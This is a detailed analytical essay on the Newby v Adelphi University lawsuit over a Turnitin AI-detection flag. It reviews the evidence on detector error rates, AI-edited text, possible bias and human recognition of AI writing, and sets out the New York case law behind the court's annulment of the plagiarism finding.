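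The AI-written essays that a detector misses have little effect on how far its flags can be trusted. In the earlier example, AI wrote 500 of 10,000 essays. If a detector caught only 55% of those and wrongly flagged 0.02% of the rest, it would flag about 275 AI-written essays and two human-written ones, so a flag would be right more than 99% of the time. Even if the rate of wrong flags were at its upper limit of 0.11%, a flag would be right about 96% of the time. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no mistakes by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, although that sample is too small to establish such a low rate. If these rates held for undergraduate essays, a flag from such a detector would be strong evidence, and a college would be right to take it seriously.

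Essays are different from abstracts, and none of these tests included Turnitin. The nearest evidence on young people's writing comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which tested Pangram and GPTZero on real application essays written before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only a plain "AI" label counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident results also counted. A college that treats "partly AI" as proof of cheating is using a much less reliable test than the one advertised.

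In one of a few independent tests of Turnitin, Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University and founder of an AI company, ran 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text through the detector. Turnitin flagged none of the entirely human-written ones, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). But the sample was small, and even if all 81 essays had been human-written, zero flags would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 4%.

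Turnitin was less accurate at estimating how much of an essay was AI text. Its scores were often too high for essays with 15% to 40% AI text, and consistently too low for those with 70% to 100%. The low scores are unfavourable to Newby because they suggest that Turnitin does not readily give very high scores. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that scores at least rose with the amount of AI text, and that a score should be the "kick-off to a conversation" between teacher and student.

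*Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts* (Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah, 2026) tested Turnitin and Originality.ai on 192 texts, including student essays by learners of English and texts that mixed human and AI writing. Academic Jobs, a careers website, gives their overall accuracy as 61% for Turnitin and 69% for Originality.ai. Both programs did badly on the mixed texts, and accuracy counts missed AI writing as well as false positives. Turnitin rejects accuracy as a measure because a program that labelled everything as human would be 99% accurate on a set with one AI-written text in a hundred. An accused student needs to know the false positive rate, which could be high or low in a program with 61% accuracy.

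### Text edited with AI, and Grammarly

Most of these tests compare text that a person wrote alone with text that AI wrote or rewrote. Many students do something in between, and detectors handle it badly. Saha and Feizi had five AI models polish 300 human-written texts to different degrees, which gave 14,713 versions. Some of the lightest edits only added commas, corrected capitals and changed a few words. When an older model, Llama 2, made "extremely minor" edits, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the results, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

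Those rates probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. Saha and Feizi chose cut-offs of 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero, on a scale from 0 to 1, because these gave the best overall accuracy on their own samples. Even texts with very low scores could therefore be flagged. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used a cut-off of 0.5 and still found a large effect. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%.

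Whether such a flag is an error depends on the rules of the course. The flag is correct if the professor bans all use of AI, but it wrongly implicates an honest student if the professor allows help with grammar. Jabarian and Imas recommend that educational institutions insist on a very low false positive rate, partly so that detectors don't flag students who used a program like Grammarly for light help. But Pangram flagged most of the lightly edited abstracts even though it flagged none of the originals, which suggests that a low false positive rate would not protect these students.

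Students who want to hide AI use may avoid detection more easily. In the same study, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites remained detectable after being run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords AI text to evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram still recognised text processed by one such tool, StealthGPT, so whether a humanizer works evidently depends on the tool and the detector.

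Turnitin says that in its own tests, correcting spelling, grammar and punctuation with Grammarly usually did not cause a flag, but that text from Grammarly's drafting and paraphrasing features probably will. Bordalejo, Pafumi and colleagues (2025), however, began the research for *Scarlet Cloak and the Forest Adventure* after noticing that AI detectors were flagging the output of tools like Grammarly.

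If Turnitin's account is right, ordinary grammar corrections are unlikely to explain a score of 100%. In Oelze's version of the meeting, Newby said he had used Grammarly, but that would then explain the score only if he had let the program write or rephrase much of the essay. Newby denies using it for the essay at all, and on his account the score was a false positive. The score is consistent with both accounts. It also cannot show whether AI composed the text or thoroughly reworded a student's own draft, as the University of Kentucky points out.

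### Writers whom detectors may misjudge

Liang and colleagues' test of detectors on TOEFL essays is still the best-known evidence that detectors can be unfair to a group. When they then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average false positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. The essays looked more human to the detectors after AI had edited them, which suggests that the detectors had been flagging the essays for their limited range of words.

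Those detectors date from 2023, and later results are mixed. In its white paper, Turnitin reports almost identical false positive rates for learners of English (0.86%) and native speakers (0.87%). This is again the company's own test, though it used public collections of learner writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested seven research methods on academic texts written by non-native writers between 2018 and 2022, and found false positive rates from 0.2% to 100%. A method that flags every text has a badly chosen cut-off and would presumably flag native speakers' texts too, so the highest rates are poor evidence of bias. But the range shows that the old 61.3% figure should not be applied to a current product, and that one detector's good result should not be assumed for others.

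Much less is known about autistic and other neurodivergent writers. Montclair State University's guide for its teachers, *Automatic Detection of AI Writing*, says only that studies are under way on whether detectors are biased against them. Turnitin lists second-language learners and students in less common subjects among the groups it took care to include in its training data. It does not list neurodivergent students, and its white paper reports no separate error rate for them.

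AI detectors could plausibly be biased against autistic students, because Turnitin warns about text with little structural variation and some autistic students may write in an unusually regular or formal way. But a diagnosis doesn't predict how any individual writes, and Newby's case can't serve as an example because nobody has established that his score was a false positive.

A proper test would compare Turnitin's false positive rates on essays written before ChatGPT by neurodivergent students and by classmates in the same courses. To reliably detect a doubling of the rate from 1% to 2%, researchers would need more than 2,000 essays from each group, and few universities could collect that many with the students' diagnoses and consent. Until someone runs such a test, claims that Turnitin does or does not discriminate against autistic students lack direct support.

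### Whether readers can recognise AI writing

Adelphi also relied on Oelze's ten years of grading papers. ChatGPT had existed for only about two of those years. The research also suggests that a different kind of experience matters more than years of grading.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) state their main finding in their title, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. They compared such readers with leading detectors, including GPTZero and a version of Pangram trained to recognise humanized text. Jabarian and Imas accept that these experts can spot AI writing, and object only that there are too few of them for the volume of text. So a reader who knows chatbots well may have good grounds for saying, as Oelze did, that an essay sounds machine-made. It is unclear whether Oelze knew chatbots that well, and his later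 remark that professors were struggling to recognise AI use does not suggest much confidence.

Other readers did very badly in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which asked them to judge texts of five kinds, from purely human to purely AI-generated. They were right 19% of the time. They recognised only five of 30 human-written texts, taking 12 for a mixture of human and AI writing and 13 for AI-written. They also mistook 10 of 30 AI-generated texts for human ones. Their judgements showed practically no agreement with those of three detectors, including ZeroGPT and Grammarly's. The numbers are small, but mistaking human work for AI is the error that would harm an honest student.

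Teachers who are not looking for AI seldom notice it. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), researchers at the University of Reading in England added ChatGPT's answers to the exam scripts that academics were marking. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the markers gave these answers grades equal to or better than the students' and almost never flagged them as problematic. Some markers may have had suspicions but kept quiet because they could not prove anything. The experiment therefore shows how much AI text goes unreported, but not how often teachers are wrong when they do report a suspicion.

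Oelze also knew Newby's earlier work, whereas most readers in these experiments had no earlier work to compare. A teacher can reasonably ask about a sudden change in a student's writing, which a detector score for a single essay cannot show. But such a change is better evidence of outside help than of AI, and Newby had told Oelze about his tutors.

A teacher's suspicion adds more to a flag the more often he suspects AI-written essays than human-written ones. If he finds 60% of AI-written essays suspicious and 20% of human-written ones, his suspicion would raise the illustrative 82% to about 93%. If he suspected half of both kinds, it would add nothing. The calculation assumes that the teacher and the detector make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when both are reacting to smooth, generic prose.

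Knowing the score can also influence how someone reads an essay. The University of Kentucky, which recommends against using detectors in grading, warns that people tend to treat a machine's output as objective even when they know its limits. Oelze had doubted Newby's writing before the November essay, so his suspicion did not begin with its 100% score. But the published accounts do not say whether he formed his view of that essay before or after he saw the score, or whether the faculty members who reviewed the appeal knew the score when they read it.

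Some signs of AI use are easier to check than a writer's voice. Early versions of ChatGPT often invented references, which a teacher could discover by searching for the book. Chatbots that search the web do this less often, so a genuine reference is no longer strong evidence in a student's favour, but an invented one is still hard to explain. Oelze reportedly complained that Newby had used works from outside the course, which is weaker evidence of AI use. Either of them could have examined the complaint further by looking up the works and discussing their contents.

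## July to November 2025: the lawsuit and the legal test

Newby filed his petition on 18 July 2025, the summer after his first year at Adelphi. According to Marber, he asked the court to annul the university's finding, expunge the records of it, rescind the penalty and declare that Adelphi had acted arbitrarily and capriciously. He also asked for his tuition and fees back, plus related costs. Newsday reported that he sought compensation for the harm the finding had done him. Lesko told Roth that the family would leave this "to a judge to decide."

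The requests for money were the weakest part of the petition. Article 78 allows only incidental money awards, and a year's tuition hardly seems incidental to cancelling a workshop. Marber's list of requests does not mention the zero. Annulling the finding would not necessarily change that grade, since suspected AI use was only part of Oelze's reason for giving it.

### Newby's arguments

Newby relied heavily on Oelze's email of 4 December 2024. He argued that Oelze had disavowed the accusation in that email, so the violation report and the Denial had no rational basis. He also argued that Adelphi had failed to follow its own policies, that Turnitin was "not sufficiently accurate" to support the finding, and that the university had ignored the effect of his disabilities.

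Newby's argument about Turnitin was hard to win because a court does not have to choose the best detector or set an acceptable error rate. A program with a claimed false positive rate below 1% is probably reasonable evidence when it is one item among several. His complaint that nobody had weighed the two 0% results against the 100% score was stronger, because it did not require him to prove that Turnitin was wrong.

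Newsday similarly describes the disability argument as a complaint that Adelphi had failed to consider something relevant. A discrimination claim would also have required facts connecting the disability with the university's decision to discipline the student. In *Fisher v New York Univ* (2026), a later case in the New York Supreme Court in Manhattan, Justice David Cohen dismissed a nursing student's disability discrimination claims because the student had alleged no such facts.

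### Adelphi's motion to dismiss

Adelphi asked Marber on 29 September to dismiss the petition. It argued that "rational evidence" supported the violation report and the Denial, citing Oelze's teaching experience and his reading of the essay's content. It also relied on Turnitin's detector, which it called "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday. On procedure, it argued that only the Code of Academic Integrity applied.

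Adelphi had to show only that it had reasonable grounds to think Newby had used AI, not prove that this had happened. A 100% score and the opinion of a professor who knew the student's earlier work might well have been enough if the official had also considered the student's reply. The procedural argument was important to Adelphi because the university could say little in defense of its procedure if the Code of Conduct applied.

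The motion rested on a rule that lets a court end a case early on "documentary evidence". The documents must "utterly refute" the facts the other side alleges and conclusively establish a defence. For example, if a student sued for a refund and the college produced a contract, signed by the student, that ruled out refunds, the contract could end the case because nobody could seriously dispute its terms. Court records, mortgages and deeds can also qualify.

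Letters, emails and affidavits do not count as documentary evidence, since they usually give one person's account of disputed events. Adelphi had submitted mainly internal memos, emails and affirmations (formal written statements much like affidavits), so Marber later denied its motion. The rule restricts only a party seeking to end a case early in this way, so Newby could still use Oelze's email as evidence that the decision was irrational.

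WABC and Newsday reported in October that the hearing was scheduled for November. At the hearing, Adelphi's lawyers repeated their argument about the two codes. Marber raised a different problem, which was that LaCombe had issued the Determination and had then been responsible for the appeal against it.

### Why a court can review a private college

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the government, so a public university must give a student fair notice and a chance to respond before suspending him. A private university generally has no such constitutional duty. Marber had applied this distinction in *Matter of Hall v Hofstra Univ* (2018), a New York Supreme Court case about another private university on Long Island. The student complained that Hofstra had used statements from absent witnesses and had not called witnesses who could help him. Marber rejected his due process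 claims because Hofstra was private and he had not shown that the state was involved.

Article 78 also applies to private colleges. It covers a "body or officer", a term that New York law defines broadly enough to include corporations, and courts use it to hold private colleges to their published rules. In *In re Pittman v. Adelphi University*, an appeal court said that a private university "need only ensure that its published rules are substantially observed", according to FindLaw's text of the decision.

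A student's procedural rights at a private college therefore depend largely on its handbook. If the handbook promises an adviser, a court can require one, but otherwise a student who faced the accusation alone may have no remedy. The dispute over Adelphi's two codes mattered because Newby would probably have lost his claim to an adviser if Adelphi had been right about which one applied.

### The two questions, and the cases they come from

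A court can rule against a college that acted arbitrarily and capriciously or did not substantially follow its own rules. Courts can also overturn a penalty so excessive that it "shocks one's sense of fairness", but a three-hour workshop was unlikely to meet that standard.

Marber took the test from earlier decisions, including three that the university or college won. The oldest is *Maas v. Cornell Univ* (1999), from the New York Court of Appeals. In 1994, four students accused James Maas, a tenured psychology professor, of sexual harassment. After five days of hearings, a faculty committee unanimously found that he had harassed them. Maas kept his post but faced conditions on his conduct with students and possible effects on his pay and promotion. He sued Cornell for breach of contract and negligence, arguing in part that the university had broken its own procedures.

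The Court of Appeals held that Cornell's internal procedures were not a contract that Maas could enforce in this way. He might have obtained review under Article 78, but he opposed Cornell's suggestion to convert the case and changed his mind too late. Marber cited the case for the principle that courts have a "restricted role" in university disputes. In *Fisher*, Cohen quotes the reason from *Maas*, which is that universities' decisions involve "highly specialized professional judgment" that the institutions are mostly better suited to make.

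In *Matter of Hyman v Cornell Univ* (2011), the New York Appellate Division considered the case of a graduate student who had kept emailing a senior professor after he asked her to stop. In 2004 she agreed to end all contact, but two years later she copied him on a complaint to Cornell's president. A hearing board found that she had harassed him, reprimanded her and ordered her to have no contact with him. She argued that Cornell had given her no written notice of the charges, delayed the case and prevented her from calling witnesses. The court found no support for these claims in the record and ample evidence for the board's conclusion.

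The rule that helped Newby most came from *Hyman*, which held that a court can annul a decision that fails on either question. But the judges in *Hyman* also rejected the student's challenge to how Cornell read its own code, because Cornell's reading was "neither unreasonable nor irrational". Adelphi could have asked for the same deference to its view that plagiarism cases belonged only under the Code of Academic Integrity. Marber cites *Hyman* several times but does not discuss that part of the ruling.

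The wording of the two questions comes from *Matter of VanHouten v Mount St. Mary Coll* (2016), another Appellate Division decision. Mount Saint Mary, a private college north of New York City, had expelled a student for disrupting classes in autumn 2013. Staff first gave him strategies for controlling his behaviour. When a professor complained again, they met him and told him who had complained, when and about what. They let him see the file, held a hearing and allowed an appeal to the college's president. The process took less than four weeks from the last complaint. The judges upheld the expulsion in one paragraph of reasoning that mostly listed these steps.

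*VanHouten* also shows why the threshold for evidence is low. New York courts apply a stricter test, substantial evidence review, only when the law requires a hearing at which the decision-maker takes evidence. No law required the college's hearing, which it held under its own code, so the stricter test did not apply. The same would be true of Adelphi's procedure.

### How much deference colleges receive

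Adelphi had done well under this test before. In *Durand v Adelphi University* (2008), decided by another judge of the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County, a student challenged a one-year suspension for theft. Another student had admitted stealing a wallet and said Durand took part. Durand said he had only gone with her and had not known the bank cards were stolen. The judge left it to Adelphi to decide which of them to believe. Adelphi had offered Durand a formal hearing, let a professor speak for him at the conference he chose instead, shown him the security video and sent his appeal to a vice president.

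Justice Lynn Kotler, a Manhattan judge of the same court, also declined to intervene in *Matter of Pauyo v Adelphi Univ* (2018). Adelphi had dismissed a social work student after two organisations ended her practical training with them. The student blamed poor supervision and an unsuitable placement. Kotler wrote that the court could not replace Adelphi's judgement with its own on whether the student should continue.

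The most relevant of these cases was *Pittman*, which the Appellate Division decided on 30 July 2025, 12 days after Newby sued. Adelphi had dismissed a nursing student over incidents in April and May 2021, under its Code of Conduct and the nursing handbook. The university called him to a disciplinary conference, its student conduct office found him responsible, and the dean of the nursing college heard his appeal. The Appellate Division held that Adelphi had substantially followed its procedures and had not acted arbitrarily. That court's decisions bind trial judges in Nassau County, so Marber had to follow its statement of the law.

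Adelphi had won *Pittman* with a motion to dismiss, before answering the petition. That motion was broader than the one against Newby, as Marber describes it. It relied on documentary evidence but also argued that the petition failed to state a claim, and it came with the full record of the disciplinary case. The appeal judges treated it as an argument on the merits, which a court may do when the papers set out both sides fully and leave no dispute about the facts. Marber used the same approach to rule for Newby without waiting for Adelphi's answer.

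These victories helped Adelphi less than they appear to. In *Durand* and *Pittman*, the university had used the procedure in its Code of Conduct, and someone other than the first decision-maker had heard the appeal. In Newby's case, it argued that the Code of Conduct did not apply, and LaCombe handled both the initial decision and the appeal.

*Hall* was a better guide to what Marber might do, because she had annulled Hofstra's decision despite rejecting the student's due process claims. Hofstra had suspended the student for a semester for dating violence after an argument with his girlfriend on a boat in April 2016. She complained the next day, but Hofstra did not start formal proceedings for more than ten months, although its policy described a process lasting up to 60 days. In the meantime, it banned him from all residence halls and distributed a poster with his photograph. He also lost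 touch with a security guard who had seen part of the argument.

Marber found that the delay had seriously harmed his defence. She also criticised Hofstra for not disciplining the girlfriend, who had admitted slapping him while he slept and hitting him again later. She wrote that perfect compliance with a policy was not necessary, but that these departures together made the decision arbitrary and capricious. She annulled the finding and ordered Hofstra to remove the notice of sanctions from his file.

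These few cases cannot show how often students win, but they fit a pattern. Judges readily defer to a college's judgement of a student's conduct or ability, but they are less forgiving when the college has broken a promise in its own rules and the student has suffered for it. *Fisher*, decided about ten weeks after the Newby ruling, also fits. Cohen upheld New York University's dismissal of a student for cheating in examinations, finding that the university had followed its procedures. The university had computer records, and according to its appeal decision the student had admitted taking an examination for someone else.

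The courts' reasons for deference apply only partly to an accusation of using AI. In *Hall*, Marber quoted an older ruling by the Court of Appeals that suspensions unrelated to academic achievement are "quite closely akin to the day-to-day work of the judiciary", which is why judges examine them more closely than grades. A history professor is much better placed than a judge to decide whether an essay answers the question, which is an academic judgement. But who wrote the essay is a question of fact, closer to those that courts usually decide. Oelze's experience was relevant to both questions, but it gave a court less reason to defer on who wrote the essay.

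### The four-month deadline

Newby's petition appears to have been late. The usual limit is four months after a decision "becomes final and binding", under the New York State Senate's *Civil Practice Law & Rules § 217*. LaCombe refused the appeal on 7 December 2024, so the period would normally have ended on 7 April 2025. Newby sued more than three months after that. Even counting from 2 January, the deadline for completing the workshop, the period would have ended on 2 May.

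Marber does not mention the deadline, and the press coverage does not explain it. Two law firms analysed the ruling for educational institutions, LCW in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) and Steptoe in its guidance on AI and plagiarism, but neither discusses the deadline. The court's file on the case, which runs to at least 57 documents, may contain an explanation.

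Adelphi may not have argued that the case was filed too late. In New York, a judge usually considers lateness only if the party being sued objects. Marber describes Adelphi's motion as resting only on documentary evidence, which the rules cover in a separate paragraph from lateness. A court used the lateness paragraph to dismiss a student's claims in *Doe v State University*, according to the case-summary site Midpage. Adelphi might still have objected in an answer, but Marber decided the case without one.

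It is less clear why Adelphi would have passed up such a strong defence. The two sides may have agreed to extend the time limit while they tried to settle. Adelphi may also have made a later decision that restarted the time limit, although the petition would have been in time only if that decision came on or after 18 March 2025. Further letters asking Adelphi to reconsider would probably not have been enough. In a 2025 decision on the New York Courts website, a judge held that a request for reconsideration does not pause the time limit, even if the agency reviews the request or negotiates. Adelphi's lawyers could also have overlooked the defence, but that seems less likely because it is a standard one in these cases.

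Other students have lost because of the four-month limit. New York Appellate Digest's *An Article 78 Proceeding Is the Proper Vehicle for a Student* (2017) describes a student whom a private college dismissed after a failing grade. The student missed the deadline and sued for breach of contract instead, but the Appellate Division held that the limit still applied. It reached a similar result in *Rutkoski v New York Univ*, published by the New York Courts, where a student had presented a dispute over examinations as discrimination and breach of contract.

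In *Doe v Trustees of Columbia Univ. in the City of N.Y* (2026), a New York Supreme Court judge in Manhattan dismissed a petition by five students whom Columbia and Barnard College had disciplined over a protest. The students filed on the last permitted day, but only their lawyer had signed the petition, and their own sworn statements arrived four days later. The judge quoted an earlier ruling that failure to file a valid petition in time is a "nonwaivable, jurisdictional defect". Read broadly, those words would mean that Adelphi could not have waived an objection to a late petition by staying silent. But the problem in *Doe* was an invalid petition, and both colleges had objected to it. A student who waited seven months after a final decision, as Newby did, would still be taking a serious risk.

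## 28 January 2026: what the court decided and what it left undecided

Marber ruled a little over six months after Newby sued. She denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss, which alone would only have let the case continue. She also decided the petition in Newby's favour, without waiting for Adelphi to file a formal answer, and explained why in three paragraphs.

Marber gave four reasons. Oelze's email had undermined his own accusation, Newby had not had an adviser of his choice, LaCombe had not considered the two detector results in Newby's favour, and LaCombe had handled both the original decision and the appeal. These reasons are not equally strong, but Marber did not rank them or indicate whether any would have been enough alone.

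### The professor's email

Marber wrote that LaCombe's two decisions were "clearly predicated upon" the violation report, so they could be no sounder than the report. She also wrote that Oelze's email of 4 December "at a minimum, undermines both the strength and substance" of the report's plagiarism claims. She concluded that the violation report and the Denial were "without valid basis and devoid of reason".

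The link between the report and LaCombe's decisions is hard to dispute, because both decisions relied on Oelze's judgement and Marber mentions no investigation by LaCombe himself.

Her reading of the email is more doubtful. Newby's lawyers had called it a disavowal, and by writing "at a minimum" she stopped short of agreeing with them. Oelze's email expresses surprise at the procedure but no clear change of mind about the essay. Newby does not seem to have read it as a retraction either. In his appeal request the next day, he still complained of Oelze's mistake, and he would probably have said so if he thought Oelze had just cleared him. The law firm LCW's summary of the ruling describes the email as showing that Oelze expected the integrity office to evaluate the matter independently, which is a point about procedure.

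Oelze sent the email to Newby, and Marber does not say that LaCombe saw it before refusing the appeal. If LaCombe had not seen it, the email could show that the accusation was weaker than he had reason to believe, but not that he ignored a warning.

Under a test this lenient, an accusation may be "undermined" without being "devoid of reason". The 100% score and Oelze's comments on voice and vocabulary remained after 4 December, and Marber does not explain why they no longer counted.

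The email better supports a different argument. Oelze's and LaCombe's messages suggest that each left the judgement to the other. If so, nobody at Adelphi had weighed the evidence before the Determination, which would make the finding easy to call arbitrary. Marber quotes the passage that would support this argument, but she did not state her conclusion in those terms.

### The missing adviser

Marber rejected Adelphi's argument that only its Code of Academic Integrity applied. She wrote that the Code of Conduct "equally applies to allegations of plagiarism" because it covers individual student conduct matters without restriction and makes no exception for conduct that the other code also prohibits. Newby therefore had the right to an adviser, and Adelphi had not given him the opportunity to consult one.

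This is a sensible way to read two overlapping sets of rules, particularly when the university wrote both. The weakness is that she seems to have asked which reading was better without giving the university the deference that the New York Appellate Division gave Cornell in *Hyman*, a case she cites on this point.

Another judge had been more cautious about a similar overlap five months earlier. In *Otero v Pace Univ*, Moyne (2025) considered the dismissal of a doctoral student who had admitted unauthorised communication over Zoom during a final examination. Under Pace's integrity code, her case should have gone to a conduct committee when she refused to sign a form stating that she had "colluded to cheat". Her department dismissed her under a separate manual before that happened, and Pace argued that this made the committee unnecessary. Moyne did not find that argument sufficient, but he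 also did not rule that the integrity code overrode the manual. He told Pace to complete or clearly resolve the skipped process and reconsider the dismissal.

Adelphi could also have questioned whether it had denied Newby anything. The Student Bill of Rights lets a student "be accompanied by" an adviser but does not oblige the university to supply one. Marber records no request for an adviser before the Determination and no refusal of one. Newby's best reply would be that the right was of little use when Adelphi regarded the code containing it as irrelevant and LaCombe held no meeting to which he could have brought anyone. An adviser might still have helped with the written objections, for example by suggesting that Newby attach a statement from his Bridges tutor.

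### The two contrary detector results

The Code of Conduct also promises a "meaningful opportunity to be heard" and findings based on a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning a violation must be more likely than not. Marber held that LaCombe "failed to even consider" the results from Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT when issuing the Denial.

Newby had sent LaCombe those results on the day Oelze accused him. Deciding what is more likely than not requires looking at both sides, but LaCombe mentioned only Oelze's side when he gave his reason for the Denial.

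However, his silence about the results does not prove that nobody looked at them. The faculty reviewers may have seen both scores and given them little weight, which would have been defensible. Marber mentions no evidence of what they read and seems to have drawn her conclusion from the Denial itself.

A university that gives such short reasons has trouble adding to them later. New York Appellate Digest's *The Judge Should Not Have Denied the Motion to Dismiss* describes a December 2024 case in which a co-operative housing board refused to let an owner convert an office into a home. The trial judge upheld the refusal for reasons that were not in the board's letter. The Appellate Division reversed, partly because a court may judge such a decision only on the grounds given when it was made. Adelphi, like the board, is a private body. If the same rule applied, the university's lawyers could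 show that the reviewers had considered the two results in December 2024, but could not supply a reason for rejecting those results that nobody had at the time.

### One official for the decision and the appeal

Marber had raised LaCombe's double role at the hearing. In the opinion she wrote that such a policy "would deliberately thwart" a student's right to a meaningful appeal and make the word "inconsequential". "Deliberately" goes further than what she describes, because she cites no evidence that Adelphi designed the arrangement to defeat appeals, but her argument does not depend on intent.

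The obvious reply is that a faculty group, not LaCombe, decided the appeal. Marber quotes LaCombe's sentence about the group when she sets out the facts but does not return to it in her reasoning. The reply would hold if professors independent of LaCombe reconsidered the whole case and he merely passed on their conclusion. The published accounts don't establish that, because they omit who chose the reviewers, whether they read Newby's objections, and whether LaCombe had to follow their view.

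It is not certain when they met. According to Newsday, LaCombe wrote that he had sent them the appeal request, which would place their review between Thursday 5 December and Saturday 7 December. LCW writes that the group "had already concluded" that the evidence was good enough, which suggests that they reviewed it earlier and did not look at it again. The words Marber quotes fit both versions. Newsday's is more likely because it reports LaCombe's own account from the court papers.

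Adelphi might also have argued that it had followed its own rules. If the Code of Academic Integrity sent appeals to the integrity officer, LaCombe did what it required. Marber's answer depends on the meaning of "appeal." A college that promises an appeal has promised more than a chance to ask the same person to reconsider, and most students would understand it that way.

Moyne faced a milder version of the problem in *Otero*. The student believed that some members of the appeals committee had also served on the committee that recommended her dismissal, and Pace replied that its manual did not forbid this. Moyne wrote only that the appearance of partiality "could be a factor" and told Pace to review the committee's membership. Newby had a stronger case on this point because the Determination and the Denial both came from LaCombe.

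### Which reasons could have carried the result

The appeal point is the safest of the four because it depends on the code that Adelphi agreed applied and on letters that LaCombe wrote himself. It would survive even if a higher court accepted Adelphi's argument about the Code of Conduct, unless Adelphi could show that the faculty group had actually decided the appeal.

Without the Code of Conduct, the adviser point would fail, and the detector point could no longer rely on the code's promise of a meaningful hearing or its preponderance standard. But a decision made without looking at the accused student's main evidence could still be challenged as made without regard to the facts. The email would probably not have been enough on its own.

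Commentators disagree about which reason mattered most. Steptoe's guidance for universities focuses on the evidence Adelphi did not consider and does not mention the email.

The email may have mattered more for the remedy than for the result. When a college has used a faulty procedure, a judge can send the case back and order the college to do it properly, as Moyne did. Marber could have told Adelphi to reconsider the essay with an adviser present and all three detector scores considered, and to have a different official hear any appeal. But there was no reason to send the case back if the accusation itself had no valid basis. She did not strictly need to reach that conclusion to annul the finding, since in *Hall* she had annulled one for procedural failures without it. But if an appeal court had rejected her view of the email and upheld the rest of her ruling, a new decision by Adelphi would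 have been a natural outcome.

### Deciding the case without an answer

In an Article 78 case, the answer is the college's formal response to the petition, and it normally comes with the record of the disciplinary decision. Adelphi had not filed an answer because it had first asked Marber to dismiss the case. Under the rule quoted in *Tobin v. Ford*, another New York decision, if a motion to dismiss is denied, "the court shall permit the respondent to answer".

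Marber relied on the exception for cases in which the papers leave no dispute about the facts and losing the chance to respond would not harm the other side. She cited the New York Court of Appeals' April 2015 decision in *Matter of Katie Kickertz v. New York University*. She quoted it accurately but did not mention that the university had won on this point.

Katie Kickertz was a dental student at New York University (NYU), which required students to bring in a set amount of revenue by treating patients. The day after her graduation ceremony in May 2009, a supervisor told her that she had reached $19,093 of the required $21,000. She submitted forms for treatments that had not taken place and paid the fees herself, as she says staff told her to. NYU also accused her of falsifying a patient's chart, which she denied, and expelled her.

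She lost in the trial court and appealed. In *Matter of Kickertz v New York Univ* (2012), a majority of the Appellate Division, First Department, annulled the expulsion without an answer from NYU. The majority held that NYU had broken its own rules whichever of two ethics codes applied, partly because it had not given her a fair chance to question her accusers. Two judges dissented in part. They thought NYU had a right to answer, since the parties disagreed about which code governed and whether she had falsified the chart.

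All six New York Court of Appeals judges who took part agreed that NYU should be allowed to answer Kickertz's petition. They cancelled the ruling in her favour and sent the case back to the trial court, finding "triable issues of fact" about whether NYU had substantially followed its procedures. They did not dismiss the petition, so she could continue. The exception came from a 1984 case about a teachers' organisation, in which the same court had also described it and then found that it did not apply.

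The oral argument transcript from the New York Court of Appeals case *Matter of Kickertz v. New York University* (2015) shows why the judges were uneasy. NYU's lawyer, Ira Feinberg, explained that a university moving to dismiss argues that the student would lose even if her facts were true, and expects to present its own facts later if the motion fails. He said that a summary of the disciplinary hearing existed but was not yet before the court. Kickertz's lawyer replied that the record was already "pretty thick" and that nobody disputed what had happened at the hearing. Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman asked him, "Why in the world wouldn't we give them a chance to answer?" Judge Eugene Pigott added that a court wanting to decide a case at once should give notice so that both sides can submit everything they have. Marber mentions no such notice to Adelphi.

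The department of the Appellate Division that hears appeals from Nassau County has been strict about this too. NYPPL's *Procedural omissions results in the Appellate Division's remitting the matter* (2024), a post on a public employment law blog, reproduces a July 2024 decision about a volunteer fire captain whose fire district had removed him for confronting a superior. Another judge in Nassau County refused to dismiss his petition and, in the same order, annulled his removal. The appeal judges upheld the refusal to dismiss but overturned the rest of the order, because the district had not yet filed an answer or the record. The court had reached the same result in a case against the Yonkers school board, which New York Appellate Digest's *Where Respondents Made a Pre-Answer Motion to Dismiss* describes. In the co-operative housing case, it applied the rule to a premature decision against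 the petitioner. Marber was bound by these rulings but cites none of them.

Adelphi would therefore have had a serious argument on appeal. The best-known factual dispute, over what Newby said about Grammarly, would not have helped the university much, because none of Marber's four reasons depends on it. Evidence of what the faculty reviewers read and how far LaCombe controlled the internal appeal would have helped more, because Marber's conclusions about the detector results and that appeal both depend on those facts. The record filed with an answer would normally contain them.

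Newby could fairly respond that Adelphi had already presented its side, since it had filed about 30 documents and defended its procedure at the hearing. The Appellate Division had also decided *Pittman* without an answer, but Adelphi won that case, so losing the chance to answer did not hurt it.

An appeal on this point might well have succeeded, since Kickertz's lawyer had also insisted that the important facts about procedure were undisputed, and he lost. If Adelphi had won, the case would have returned to the trial court and Adelphi could have filed an answer, but there would have been no ruling that Newby had cheated. Adelphi would still have had to explain why the official who decided Newby's case also received his appeal.

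### The orders

Marber made these orders:

- She granted the petition and annulled the violation report and the Denial.
- She directed Adelphi to expunge Newby's academic record with respect to the violation report.
- She rescinded any sanction imposed in connection with it, which covers the workshop.
- She denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss.
- She denied "all applications not specifically addressed".

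The documents the judge annulled do not include the Determination. This probably makes no practical difference, because its penalty is gone and Adelphi has to clear the record of the accusation it was based on.

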